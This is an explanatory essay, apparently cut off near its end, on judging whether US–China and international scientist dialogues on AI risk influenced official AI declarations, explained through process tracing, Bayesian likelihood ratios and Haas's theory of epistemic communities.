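# Whether scientist dialogues have changed official AI policy: the evidence and how to judge it

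## The dialogues, the official texts and the meanings of influence

Since 2019, scientists, former officials and policy experts from China, the United States and other countries have met unofficially to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have since issued declarations, plans and joint statements on AI, and some of the language in them resembles what the experts had already agreed. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. In April 2024 the organisers of one American–Chinese expert group wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both sides wanted humans, not AI systems, to control the final decision to use such weapons. Seven months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle in Lima. Colin Kahl, who leads the American half of the group, spoke with pride of the endorsement in a 2025 Brookings webinar,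 *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*.

It is much harder to establish whether the meetings influenced the official wording than to establish the resemblance. The experts may have persuaded officials, directly or through advisers. Officials may equally have influenced the experts by telling them what their governments were already prepared to accept. Or both groups may have reacted to the same advances in AI.

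### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, participants speak for their governments and can commit their states. Track II talks take place among people who do not represent their governments, typically academics, retired officials and former military officers. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but serving officials also attend. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held Track I talks on AI in Geneva at about the same time as AI experts held a Track II meeting in Thailand (DefenseScoop, 2024).

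Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, note that participants in unofficial (Track II) dialogues can have close professional ties to their governments, so long as everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. They expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties, on average, than American participants. They cite a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear arms, where the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Such ties complicate attempts to trace influence, because a well-connected participant is better placed to carry an idea into government but is also more likely to have brought it from there.

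Track II also gives governments deniability, which suits them and frustrates researchers. R. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the group that Kahl leads, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. They therefore rely on outsiders to explore where two countries' policies might overlap, he said, and keep "total deniability in the outcomes". A government that later takes up one of these ideas has no duty to acknowledge its source, and may have good reasons not to.

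### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and IDAIS

Two series of meetings matter most here. The older is the US–China Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. In Brookings' webinar, Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the dialogue, recalled that talk of an AI arms race had spread in both capitals after successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, while the two governments communicated very little about AI. He said that norms against nuclear proliferation had emerged between two powers before spreading to others, and that the organisers hoped norms for AI might do the same. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said in the same webinar that Brookings first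 proposed the idea in July 2019 to the centre's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference.

The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, have paid for the work. The teams meet in third countries, and met online during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, the latter according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). More than 30 people took part in the Venice round in October 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A year later, in Dubai, a group of similar size worked through scenarios about non-state actors and inconsistent AI behaviour, according to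 Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

Most participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings are not laboratory scientists. Brookings describes the teams as experts in national security technology, and Kahl is a former under secretary of defense for policy. According to a critical commentary in China-US Focus, foreign policy and military professionals fill most places in Track II dialogues on AI generally, and few technical experts take part. The meetings therefore fit the term "scientist dialogue" loosely, since it refers to a Track II or Track 1.5 series on AI risk in which scientists or technical experts take a leading part.

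It fits the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) much better. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. All four are computer scientists, and Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Meetings in Beijing and Venice followed in 2024 and one in Shanghai in 2025. All four conveners attended the fifth, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, according to a Chinese-language notice from Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, organises the dialogues. It started as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme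 AI risks*.

IDAIS publishes a consensus statement from each meeting, in English and Chinese. Subjects have ranged from red lines (agreed limits on behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to cross) to AI-enabled cyberattacks. The scientists also deliver their statements in person. In Beijing they spent the second day presenting theirs to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and they met policymakers in Venice and officials again in Shanghai. One of the Venice signatories was an assistant chief executive of a Singapore government agency, so that meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

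The two series leave different evidence. An IDAIS statement has a date, a list of names and fixed wording, so anyone can compare it with a later declaration. The Brookings–Tsinghua group deliberately worked quietly, partly, Brookings explained, to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. It has published research reports and a glossary of AI terms, but until archives open, outsiders depend on the participants' own accounts of what the experts told each other and what they passed on to officials. The glossary is a poor substitute for those accounts because it was meant to compare definitions that the two governments' agencies had already published, so a term that appears both there and in a later official text may have come from a government.

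### The official texts

An official text is a document or statement from a government, a ruling party or a meeting of governments. These texts vary widely in weight. Representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The host issues a chair's statement, such as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, in its own name and does not need every participant's signature. Some agreements reach the public only through an official's account of a conversation. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their talks left disputes over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary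 Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The table lists the main dialogues alongside the main official texts and leaders' meetings. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), near the end of the table, is separate from the February 2025 Paris summit statement.

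| Date | Unofficial dialogues | Official texts and meetings |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First Brookings–Tsinghua round | |
| September 2021 | | China: ethical norms for "new generation" AI |
| December 2021 | | China: position paper on military uses of AI |
| November 2022 | | China: position paper on the ethical governance of AI |
| October 2023 | First IDAIS meeting, Ditchley Park | China: Global AI Governance Initiative |
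| November 2023 | | Bletchley summit declaration (1 November); Biden and Xi endorse official AI talks (15 November) |
| February 2024 | Ninth Brookings–Tsinghua round, Munich | |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | |
| May 2024 | | US–China official talks, Geneva; Seoul summit declaration |
| July 2024 | | Chinese Communist Party: Third Plenum decision, with a passage on AI safety |
| August 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | |
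| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice (5–8 September) | China: AI Safety Governance Framework (9 September) |
| October 2024 | 11th Brookings–Tsinghua round, Venice | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi, Lima: human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | | Paris summit statement; launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes |
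| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai (22–25 July) | China: Global AI Governance Action Plan (26 July) |
| September 2025 | | China: AI Safety Governance Framework, version 2.0 |
| October 2025 | | Trump and Xi, Busan |
| November 2025 | 13th Brookings–Tsinghua round, Dubai | |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi summit declaration |
| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi, Beijing: agreement to launch an official AI dialogue |
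| July 2026 | | World AI Conference, Shanghai: chair's statement |
| September 2026 | | Trump and Xi, Washington: agreement on an AI safety channel |
| November 2026 | | Paris Declaration (10 November); Trump and Xi, Shenzhen (19 November) |

### What a dialogue might change

People who credit a dialogue with influence can mean at least five things by it.

- The agenda, or whether a subject comes up at all. Edelman thought it remarkable that AI could be among the top five issues at a meeting of the American and Chinese presidents.
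- The wording of a text. The White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- A government's position, meaning what it accepts or refuses. In Lima, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle that Washington had already declared on its own.
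- The date at which a government takes a position. Official US–China talks on AI lapsed after May 2024, and a new round began only around Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, covered. Anyone who shortened that gap changed the date, even if both governments would have come back to the table eventually.
- The institutions that governments build. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned a series of scientific reports, which Bengio chairs and which has reached Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

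Evidence for one kind of influence is not evidence for another. The agreement on "super intelligence" is an agreement on wording, and two governments can adopt a new term without changing what they do. Hurried drafters borrow phrases from whatever text is at hand, so a distinctive phrase that appears first in a scientists' statement and then in a declaration is a fair sign that somebody read the statement, but a weak sign that it changed anybody's mind. A government may also change its position after private talks and announce the change in its own words, in which case a comparison of the two texts would miss the influence.

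Agendas are a weak guide to the rest for a different reason. AI would probably have reached the presidents' agenda without any Track II dialogue because the technology was moving so fast, and its presence there is little evidence of who shaped what they agreed. But when a subject reaches the agenda for other reasons, officials may have no worked-out proposal of their own, and a dialogue that has one ready could then greatly affect the outcome. Institutions are also ambiguous evidence, because a scientist of Bengio's standing might well have become chair of an international report even if IDAIS had never met, and a government can pay for such a report without changing its view of the risks.

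An official text does not show whether a dialogue led the government to write it sooner. Any claim that it did rests on an estimate of when the government would have acted without the dialogue.

A further difficulty is that a government may not yet have a position on a new subject. In Brookings' summary of *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers write that the dialogue could explore emerging issues before governments had fully developed their positions. If so, the experts may have helped to form a government's first position, and there would be no earlier one to compare it with. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done had the dialogue not taken place. The official texts record what it did, but researchers have to infer what it would have done otherwise.

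## How to test whether a dialogue changed a government's position

Political scientists often have to explain a single event that they cannot rerun or compare with hundreds of similar ones. One method is process tracing, in which researchers work out what evidence each rival explanation would have left within the case, then look for it. Raimondo's *Process Tracing*, an introduction for people who evaluate policies, compares this to detective work and recommends it for measures that are hard to count or test by experiment, including policy dialogue. The World Bank has used it this way. *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) describes a study of whether the Bank's research and talks with officials shaped reforms in a middle-income country, left unnamed because the subject was sensitive.

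### The causal chain and its rivals

In a hypothetical case, a scientist at a Track II dialogue between two countries in March proposes that companies be required to report serious AI accidents to their government within 60 hours. In August, a ministry in the other country publishes a draft rule with a similar reporting requirement. Crediting the dialogue with the rule means claiming that a chain of events connects them, and researchers should write down that chain before they look for evidence.

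| Link in the chain | Trace it would probably leave | How the trace could arise without influence |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist voices the idea at the dialogue | Agenda, notes of the meeting, a paper sent round beforehand | An official had suggested the idea to the scientist |
| A participant from the ministry's country takes it up | The participant's later articles argue for it and earlier ones do not | The participant read about it in a journal |
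| The participant reaches an official who works on the rule | Diary entries, a briefing note | The two meet regularly about other matters |
| The participant persuades the official | The official's emails or speeches change after the contact | An accident in the news changed the official's mind |
| The official changes the text | Dated drafts in which the duty appears after the contact | Another department asked for the same passage |

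Beach and Raimondo give a reason for every step, so the chain shows who did what and why that would have led the next person to act. In the World Bank study, they hypothesized that officials who had helped shape a reform would champion it because they felt it was theirs. In the invented case, the reason might be that the ministry had to publish a rule by the autumn and had not yet chosen a reporting deadline.

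A claim of influence assumes a good deal. If each of the five links has a 90% chance of having held, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 59% chance. Some links can be bypassed, though. At a Track 1.5 meeting, an official may hear the proposal directly. A participant who dislikes the idea may still report it home as the other side's view, and the ministry may like it.

Rival explanations need to be stated just as carefully. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, advise against comparing an explanation only with its negation, because an explanation can be false in many ways. They imagine a murder in which the police find a suspect's glove at the scene. The glove is weak evidence if the only other possible culprit is the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other possible culprit is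 a stranger. In the ministry's case, "the dialogue had no influence" covers at least three different explanations. Officials may have had the idea first and passed it to people who attended. Another adviser may have supplied it. Or a common cause, such as a widely reported accident, may have led both the scientists and the ministry to the idea.

The same evidence can count strongly against one rival explanation and barely at all against another. Fairfield and Charman give an example from Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax break for the rich in 2005. Fairfield had argued that the opposition gave way because the president publicly challenged it during an election campaign in which inequality was a major issue. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had dropped the same measure from several earlier reforms because the right resisted it.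 Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about a thousand times more probable on Fairfield's explanation than on the view that Chile's consensual institutions had produced the agreement, since those institutions had not changed in the meantime. They judged it only about twice as probable on Fairfield's explanation as on the view that the right's wealthy supporters simply had less to lose by 2005.

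### Four kinds of test

Most process tracers now use the names that Van Evera (1997) gave to four kinds of test in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*. The tests differ in how certain a trace is to appear if the explanation is true, and in how unique the trace is, meaning how hard it would be to explain any other way. Beach and Raimondo describe near-certain traces as evidence evaluators "need to find" and near-unique ones as evidence they would "love to find".

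A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither certain to appear if the dialogue changed the government's position nor unique to that explanation. An example is the reporting duty appearing in a ministry text within six months of the dialogue. A ministry that the dialogue had persuaded might take longer, and one that had never heard of the dialogue might publish such a rule anyway.

A hoop test looks for a trace that would almost certainly exist if an explanation were true, but could also exist if it were false. An explanation that fails is ruled out, while one that passes gains little support. The evaluators' website BetterEvaluation gives the example of order in time, since a cause has to come before its effect. If the reporting duty was already in a ministry draft from January, the March dialogue did not put it there. Mahoney (2012) points out in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in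 the Social Sciences* that some hoops are smaller, and so harder to pass through, and that an explanation that passes through one gains real support. If a briefing in the second week of April led to the change, the duty must be missing from every draft up to that week and present in a later one. If the ministry produced a new draft every few days and the duty appears in the first one after the briefing, few false explanations would pass by chance.

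Smoking-gun evidence would be hard to explain if the dialogue had no influence, but it may well be missing even if the dialogue had some. An example is a drafter's memo that names the dialogue as the source of the 60-hour limit. Most drafters write no such memo, so its absence means little. Mahoney also notes that the more common a type of trace is in general, the more its absence counts. If this ministry's drafters routinely note their sources, a missing note is evidence against the dialogue's influence.

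A doubly decisive test uses a trace that is both certain and unique. Van Evera's example is a bank's security camera that films the robbers' faces, which settles whether a suspect is guilty. A complete drafting file from the ministry, with a name, date and source for every change, would be nearly as decisive. Such tests are rare, as Van Evera notes, and governments seldom release drafting files while the policy is still current.

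The kind of test a clue provides depends partly on the researcher's assumptions. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which one suspect in a savage killing is a timid man. If the researcher assumes that timid men never commit such murders, the suspect fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If they seldom do, his timidity is only a straw in the wind. Assumptions also matter when an official text repeats wording from a dialogue. Beach and Raimondo treat distinctive wording as strong confirmation only when it came before the official text and nobody else had proposed anything similar. A 60-hour limit in the published rule would therefore be close to a smoking gun if only the scientist had proposed that figure beforehand, but a straw in the wind if many others in the field were already using it.

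### A worked calculation

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four labels, because evidence is stronger or weaker by degrees. They work instead with the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, converts that ratio into a change of belief. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

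In symbols, with I for influence, N for no influence, E for the evidence and the upright bar for "given":

P(I | E) / P(N | E) = P(I) / P(N) × P(E | I) / P(E | N)

Suppose researchers, before looking at any evidence, put the odds that the dialogue influenced the ministry at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. They then learn that the reporting duty appeared in a ministry text within six months. They judge that this had a probability of 0.6 if the dialogue influenced the ministry and 0.4 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

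Next the researchers find the drafter's memo. They put the chance of finding one at 0.2 if the dialogue had influence and 0.01 if it did not, since a drafter might cite a prestigious meeting to lend authority to a decision the ministry had already made. This ratio of 20 moves the odds from 1:2 to 10:1, which raises the probability of influence to 91%. Had they found the memo before they learned of the text, the probability would have risen from 25% to 87% and then to the same 91%. The order of the evidence should not affect the result, and Fairfield and Charman treat any difference as a sign of a mistake.

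Suppose they search for the memo and do not find it. The chance of finding nothing was 0.8 if the dialogue influenced the position and 0.99 if it did not, a ratio of 0.81. The probability of influence therefore falls only from 33% to 29%.

The next table puts all four tests on the same footing. Each row starts afresh from 25%, and the probabilities are again invented.

| Test and trace | Chance of the trace with influence | Chance without influence | If found, 25% becomes | If not found, 25% becomes |
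|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the duty appears in a ministry text within six months | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop: the idea came up at the dialogue before it entered any ministry draft | 0.98 | 0.6 | 35% | 2% |
| Smoking gun: a drafter's memo cites the dialogue | 0.2 | 0.01 | 87% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive: a complete drafting file traces the duty to the dialogue | 0.95 | 0.01 | 97% | 2% |

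The 0.4 probability of a matching text without influence is an average over different explanations. Suppose that one-sixth of the probability of "no influence" belongs to the explanation that officials gave the participants the idea, and that a ministry with such a plan would have a 0.9 probability of publishing it within six months. Suppose that the rest belongs to explanations in which the ministry got the idea elsewhere, and that the probability of a matching text is then 0.3. The average is still 0.4. But when the text appears, the probability that officials were the source doubles, from 12.5% to 25%, while the probability that the dialogue influenced them rises only from 25% to 33%. A quick match between what experts said and what a ministry published can therefore be better evidence that the ministry influenced the experts than the reverse.

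Fairfield and Charman recommend judging such ratios on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, the unit used for sound. Three decibels, a ratio of about 2, is roughly the smallest change in loudness that a listener notices. They suggest keeping the word "decisive" for about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. In the invented case, the matching text comes to less than 2 decibels and the memo to 13. Even the memo is well short of decisive, and it brings the probability to 91% only because the claim was not very improbable to begin with.

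### Secrecy and missing records

The size of the drop from 33% to 29% depends on how likely researchers were to find a memo if the dialogue had influence. If the ministry's files were open and its drafters nearly always named their sources, researchers might put that chance at 0.9. An empty search would then cut the probability of influence from 33% to about 5%. If the files were closed, researchers would have no chance of finding a memo even if the dialogue had influence, so the probability would stay at 33%. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows the example of a person who feels in a pocket for coins and finds none. That result is informative because the person can search the whole pocket, which is much harder to do with a foreign ministry's files.

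Van Evera describes a dispute among historians over how to interpret missing records. Some held that American leaders conspired to bring about the Spanish–American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Others replied that the leaders' diaries, private letters and official archives do not mention any conspiracy. The first group answered that good conspirators leave no records. Both sides agreed about the evidence but differed over how likely a conspiracy would have been to leave a written trace. Van Evera argues that researchers in such disputes should state and defend their estimate of that likelihood openly.

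Track II dialogues invite the same dispute because governments value their deniability. A defender of a dialogue can fairly say that the lack of a paper trail hardly counts against it. But secrecy doesn't make influence more likely, and a defender who uses it to excuse every gap also gives up the main source of strong support. When expected traces are missing, Raimondo suggests that evaluators check whether they had full access to the records and whether their sources may have hidden something.

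Researchers who lack documents usually turn to interviews, which they can also assess with likelihood ratios. Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that someone said something as evidence, without assuming that the statement is true. A dialogue's organiser who believes in the work may well say that it influenced the ministry even if it did not, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that goes against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence. In the World Bank study, the country was sensitive about outside interference, yet its head of state cited the Bank in an official speech as a reason for changing course. Beach and Raimondo had not expected this and took it as strong confirmation that the Bank's ideas had reached the top of the government.

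### What the government would have done otherwise

A memo that traced the reporting duty to the dialogue would show that the dialogue contributed to the text, but the ministry might have included the duty even if the dialogue had never met. Whether it would have is a question of counterfactual influence, which is the difference between Y(1), the ministry's policy at a given date with the dialogue, and Y(0), its policy at the same date without it, with everything else the same until the dialogue began.

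The definition does not specify what "without the dialogue" means. If the scientists had never met, the scientist with the proposal might have published it in a journal that the ministry's staff read. The dialogue would then have had little counterfactual influence, even if that scientist had a great deal. Researchers may reach a different answer if they instead imagine that the scientists met but discussed something else, so they need to say which comparison they are making.

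Influence does not always show up as a change. Van Evera warns that a valid theory can fail a test because an opposing force masks its effect. If a ministry was about to weaken an existing rule but kept it after hearing from the dialogue, the published text would not change. Y(1), the outcome with the dialogue, would look like no influence, although Y(0), the outcome without it, would have been a weaker rule.

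People who speak of a dialogue as a cause may mean any of the following.

- A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Mahoney's example is Theda Skocpol's claim that, without the solidarity of French villages, there would have been no peasant revolution in eighteenth-century France.
- A contributing cause did part of the work in the process that actually produced the outcome, whether or not the outcome would have come about without it.
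- A hastening cause brought forward something that would have happened anyway. If the ministry would otherwise have adopted the reporting duty the following March, the dialogue gained seven months. A comparison made in December would credit it with the whole rule, and a comparison made two years later would credit it with nothing.

Mahoney shows how researchers can establish necessity through an intermediate step. If the dialogue was necessary for a certain briefing, and the briefing was necessary for the reporting duty, then the dialogue was necessary for the duty. The first link is easy to show if the briefing was about the dialogue. The second is much harder, because the ministry's lawyers may have been about to copy a similar duty from the rules on aircraft accidents even without the briefing.

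The usual test for necessity is whether the ministry would have adopted the duty but for the dialogue. This "but for" test fails when the decision is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. Suppose two advisers hand the minister the same proposal on the same day, one having got it from the dialogue and the other from a trade association, and either would have been enough. Removing either source alone would not change the outcome, so the test implies that neither caused the duty, even though the minister would have done nothing if both had been absent. A similar problem arises when one cause acts first. If the dialogue persuaded the minister in April and the trade association would have done so in May, the dialogue did produce the decision, but the test shows only that it brought the decision forward by a month.

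For this reason, evaluators often make a more modest claim, called a contribution claim, that an intervention, probably together with other causes, played a real part in producing an outcome through steps they can document. Beach and Raimondo state that process tracing on its own cannot measure the size of an effect. A dialogue can therefore contribute to a rule without having any counterfactual influence on it, as in the case of the two advisers.

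Tracing the steps from the dialogue to the policy text can provide evidence that the dialogue contributed, but judging whether the government would have changed its position anyway requires other evidence. Researchers can look for other proposals the ministry was already considering, deadlines that would have forced a decision, and similar ministries that adopted the same duty without a dialogue.

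### Explanations that can both be true

Bayes' rule in this form compares explanations that exclude each other, but a dialogue and a ministry's own staff can both have shaped a rule. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), the exercises that accompany Collier's article, uses a distinction from the political scientist Sherry Zaks between mutually exclusive rivals and coincident ones, which work independently, so proving one does not test the other. Proof that the ministry's lawyers wanted a reporting duty all along would weaken the claim that the dialogue was necessary, but would not settle whether it contributed.

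Fairfield and Charman suggest rewriting the explanations so that only one can be true. For the ministry there might be five: the dialogue was overwhelmingly responsible, the dialogue was mostly responsible, the dialogue and the staff mattered about equally, the staff were mostly responsible, or the staff were overwhelmingly responsible. They admit that this requires some precision about what "mostly" means. It also adds work, because researchers must estimate how probable each piece of evidence is under all five explanations.

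Early evidence suggested to the World Bank evaluators that a domestic think tank had done more to shape the reforms than the Bank's own report. They then learned that Bank staff had met the think tank about once a month, and they compared dated documents. The think tank's earlier papers lacked many of the ideas in question. Those ideas appeared in early drafts of the Bank's report, and the think tank adopted them in its later report. Beach and Raimondo concluded that the Bank and the think tank were two routes of influence that reinforced each other, though they had first looked like rival explanations.

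This was good detective work, but it also turned the main rival explanation into another channel for the Bank's influence, and an evaluator with a favored theory can always try that. TASO advises that the more researchers alter a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence, the more they need to derive and test new predictions from the altered version. The dated drafts were such a test. Other parts of the causal chain had weaker support because the evaluators could not interview the national officials and got only a short written statement from the think tank. They settled on "very probably", which they equate with about 80%.

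### Objections and replies

Nobody measured the 0.6 or the 0.4 in the worked calculation, and critics say such figures imply more precision than the evidence supports. Fairfield and Charman largely agree, accepting that numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. They also report that a full Bayesian analysis of one case took more space than the original article, which covered four cases. Beach and Raimondo advise evaluators to use words such as "probably" in their final reports unless they can meaningfully quantify the chances.

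The numbers can show where a disagreement lies. A sceptic who began at 10% would move to 14% on learning of the ministry's text, and a believer who began at 50% would move to 60%, so the text would not bring them closer together. After the memo they would be at 77% and 97%. The conclusion is far more sensitive to the chance of finding such a memo if the dialogue had no influence. If that chance is raised from 0.01 to 0.05, the probability after the memo drops from 91% to 67%. The political scientist Andrew Bennett used 0.2 and 0.05 to illustrate a smoking gun, but Fairfield and Charman consider a ratio of 4 too weak to deserve the name. Researchers could therefore test the finding about the ministry by investigating how often its drafters cite expert meetings for show.

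Hindsight is a more serious danger for research on dialogues, because people usually take an interest in a dialogue after noticing that an official text resembles it. Suppose a dialogue aired 20 ideas, and each had an independent 10% chance of appearing in some official text within six months without any influence from the dialogue. The chance that at least one would appear is 88%, so a match is almost no evidence of influence if the researcher ignores the other 19 ideas. The World Bank evaluators also chose their case because it looked like a success, so we can't tell from their finding how often such work succeeds.

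The remedy is to list every proposal the dialogue made, including those that went nowhere, and to write down the expected traces and their probabilities before searching. Predicting the traces in advance is not always possible, since researchers often learn what to look for only from the case itself. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply by Bennett, Charman and Fairfield to critics of the method, defends going back and forth between hypotheses and evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence has the same weight whether it came to light before or after someone thought of the explanation. But researchers who think of a new explanation halfway through have to restart the calculation with it included. Fairfield and Charman also advise researchers to "mentally inhabit" the world of each rival explanation, so that they don't estimate every probability from the standpoint of their favourite.

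Pieces of evidence may also depend on each other. Suppose that five participants each tell an interviewer that the ministry took its idea from the dialogue, and that each statement is twice as likely if the dialogue influenced the ministry as if it did not. If the statements are independent, together they multiply the odds of influence by 32 and raise its probability from 33% to 94%. If four of the participants are only repeating what the fifth told them, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 50%.

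Fairfield and Charman propose judging each item of evidence in light of those already considered, so that a second statement counts only for what it adds to the first. They concede that this can be very hard when items have several connections. Using different kinds of sources helps but does not remove the problem, because an official who confirms a newspaper story may have learned it from the newspaper.

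## When dialogues and governments respond to the same causes

An official text can match experts' conclusions because both respond to the same cause, because officials gave the experts the idea, or because a dialogue's organisers invited only people who already agreed. Political scientists have a theory of how experts change governments' minds, which helps researchers know what persuasion would look like.

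### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described how networks of experts can shape what governments want. Haas called such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy, and they share four things:

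- principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would reduce it;
- standards of validity, the tests by which they judge evidence in their field;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a common set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that people will be better off.

An epistemic community differs from a profession such as economics, whose members share methods but not political aims, and from an interest group, whose members share aims but need not agree about causes. Haas expected its members to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would not do. In the international dispute over whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental lobbyists did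 not.

The scientists who sign the IDAIS statements come fairly close to this definition. They agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, that losing control of advanced systems is one way it could happen, and that governments should set red lines. It is less clear that they share standards of validity, because experts still dispute how to test whether a system is dangerous. The Brookings–Tsinghua group fits less well, since security specialists from rival countries can hold a useful discussion without agreeing about causes.

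In Haas's account, governments listen to such communities when they are unsure what they want. A government may be unsure because its success depends on what other states choose, or because it can only partly estimate the consequences of its own actions. It needs someone to explain how a process works and what each option would probably lead to; more raw data would not help much. Leaders often ask for this help only after a crisis has upset the routines and alliances they normally rely on.

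Experts then share their ideas within the community at conferences, in journals and through joint research. Some also take posts in ministries, advisory bodies or international organisations, and once one government accepts their ideas, its officials may pass them on to other governments. Haas expected a transnational community to have stronger and more lasting influence than a national one.

Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control in *The emergence of cooperation*, an article in the same special issue. The superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, so their leaders relied on theories and models to know what to expect from one, and a community of American experts supplied them. The American government chose some of these ideas as the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union. The ideas spread there, and the two governments eventually built them into the 1972 treaty that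 limited defences against ballistic missiles.

Much of this chain ran through one country's government. Soviet officials who came to think like American arms controllers could have learned this from official American proposals as well as from scientists' meetings. Adler also described the American community as factions that shared common ground against their rivals, so experts can be influential without agreeing about everything.

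### Critics and replies

Leaders may consult experts only when the advice suits them. Haas accepted much of this, noting that some leaders want experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to take the blame if it fails. But experts called in for political reasons can still steer a policy towards goals the leaders did not intend. And leaders who don't know which policy would serve their interests can't pick the advice that suits them.

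The theory faces a deeper problem if experts' consensus itself follows power. Dunlop's research review *Epistemic Communities* (2011) describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe, which found that their policy preferences varied with their political values and national context. Haas had accepted in 1992 that social pressures shape technical advice, but argued that they do not affect all experts equally. He cited corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their scientific beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs. But a case in the special issue showed the theory's limits. John Ikenberry found that the economists who planned the post-war economic order could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas concluded that the distribution of power among states strongly limits how far governments act on experts' preferences.

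David Toke, another critic, argued that Haas credited experts with influence that belonged to interest groups and social movements. Replying to Toke in *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop agreed that the theory had trouble with experts' relations to other groups, but denied that it treated experts or their knowledge as superior. In *'Neutral' experts?*, Rietig (2014) studied the United Nations climate negotiations of 2009 to 2011 and found that deep knowledge, long involvement and good networks made experts' input more useful to government representatives. It also helped if experts approached governments themselves, as policy entrepreneurs do when they put time and reputation into getting an idea adopted. But good networks also make influence harder to trace, since well-connected experts may have got their ideas from officials.

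The theory is widely cited but has seldom been tested. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few identified a community by its four shared elements. Most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research had looked only at scientists. So the theory describes how a scientist dialogue could change a government's position, but it gives little basis for saying how often that happens.

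### Four patterns behind the same match

Researchers can draw each explanation as a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. If the dialogue influences the government, arrows run from the experts' discussion to the participants who brief officials, and from them to the official text. If an outside event influences both, arrows run from that event to each, and no arrow connects the dialogue and the government.

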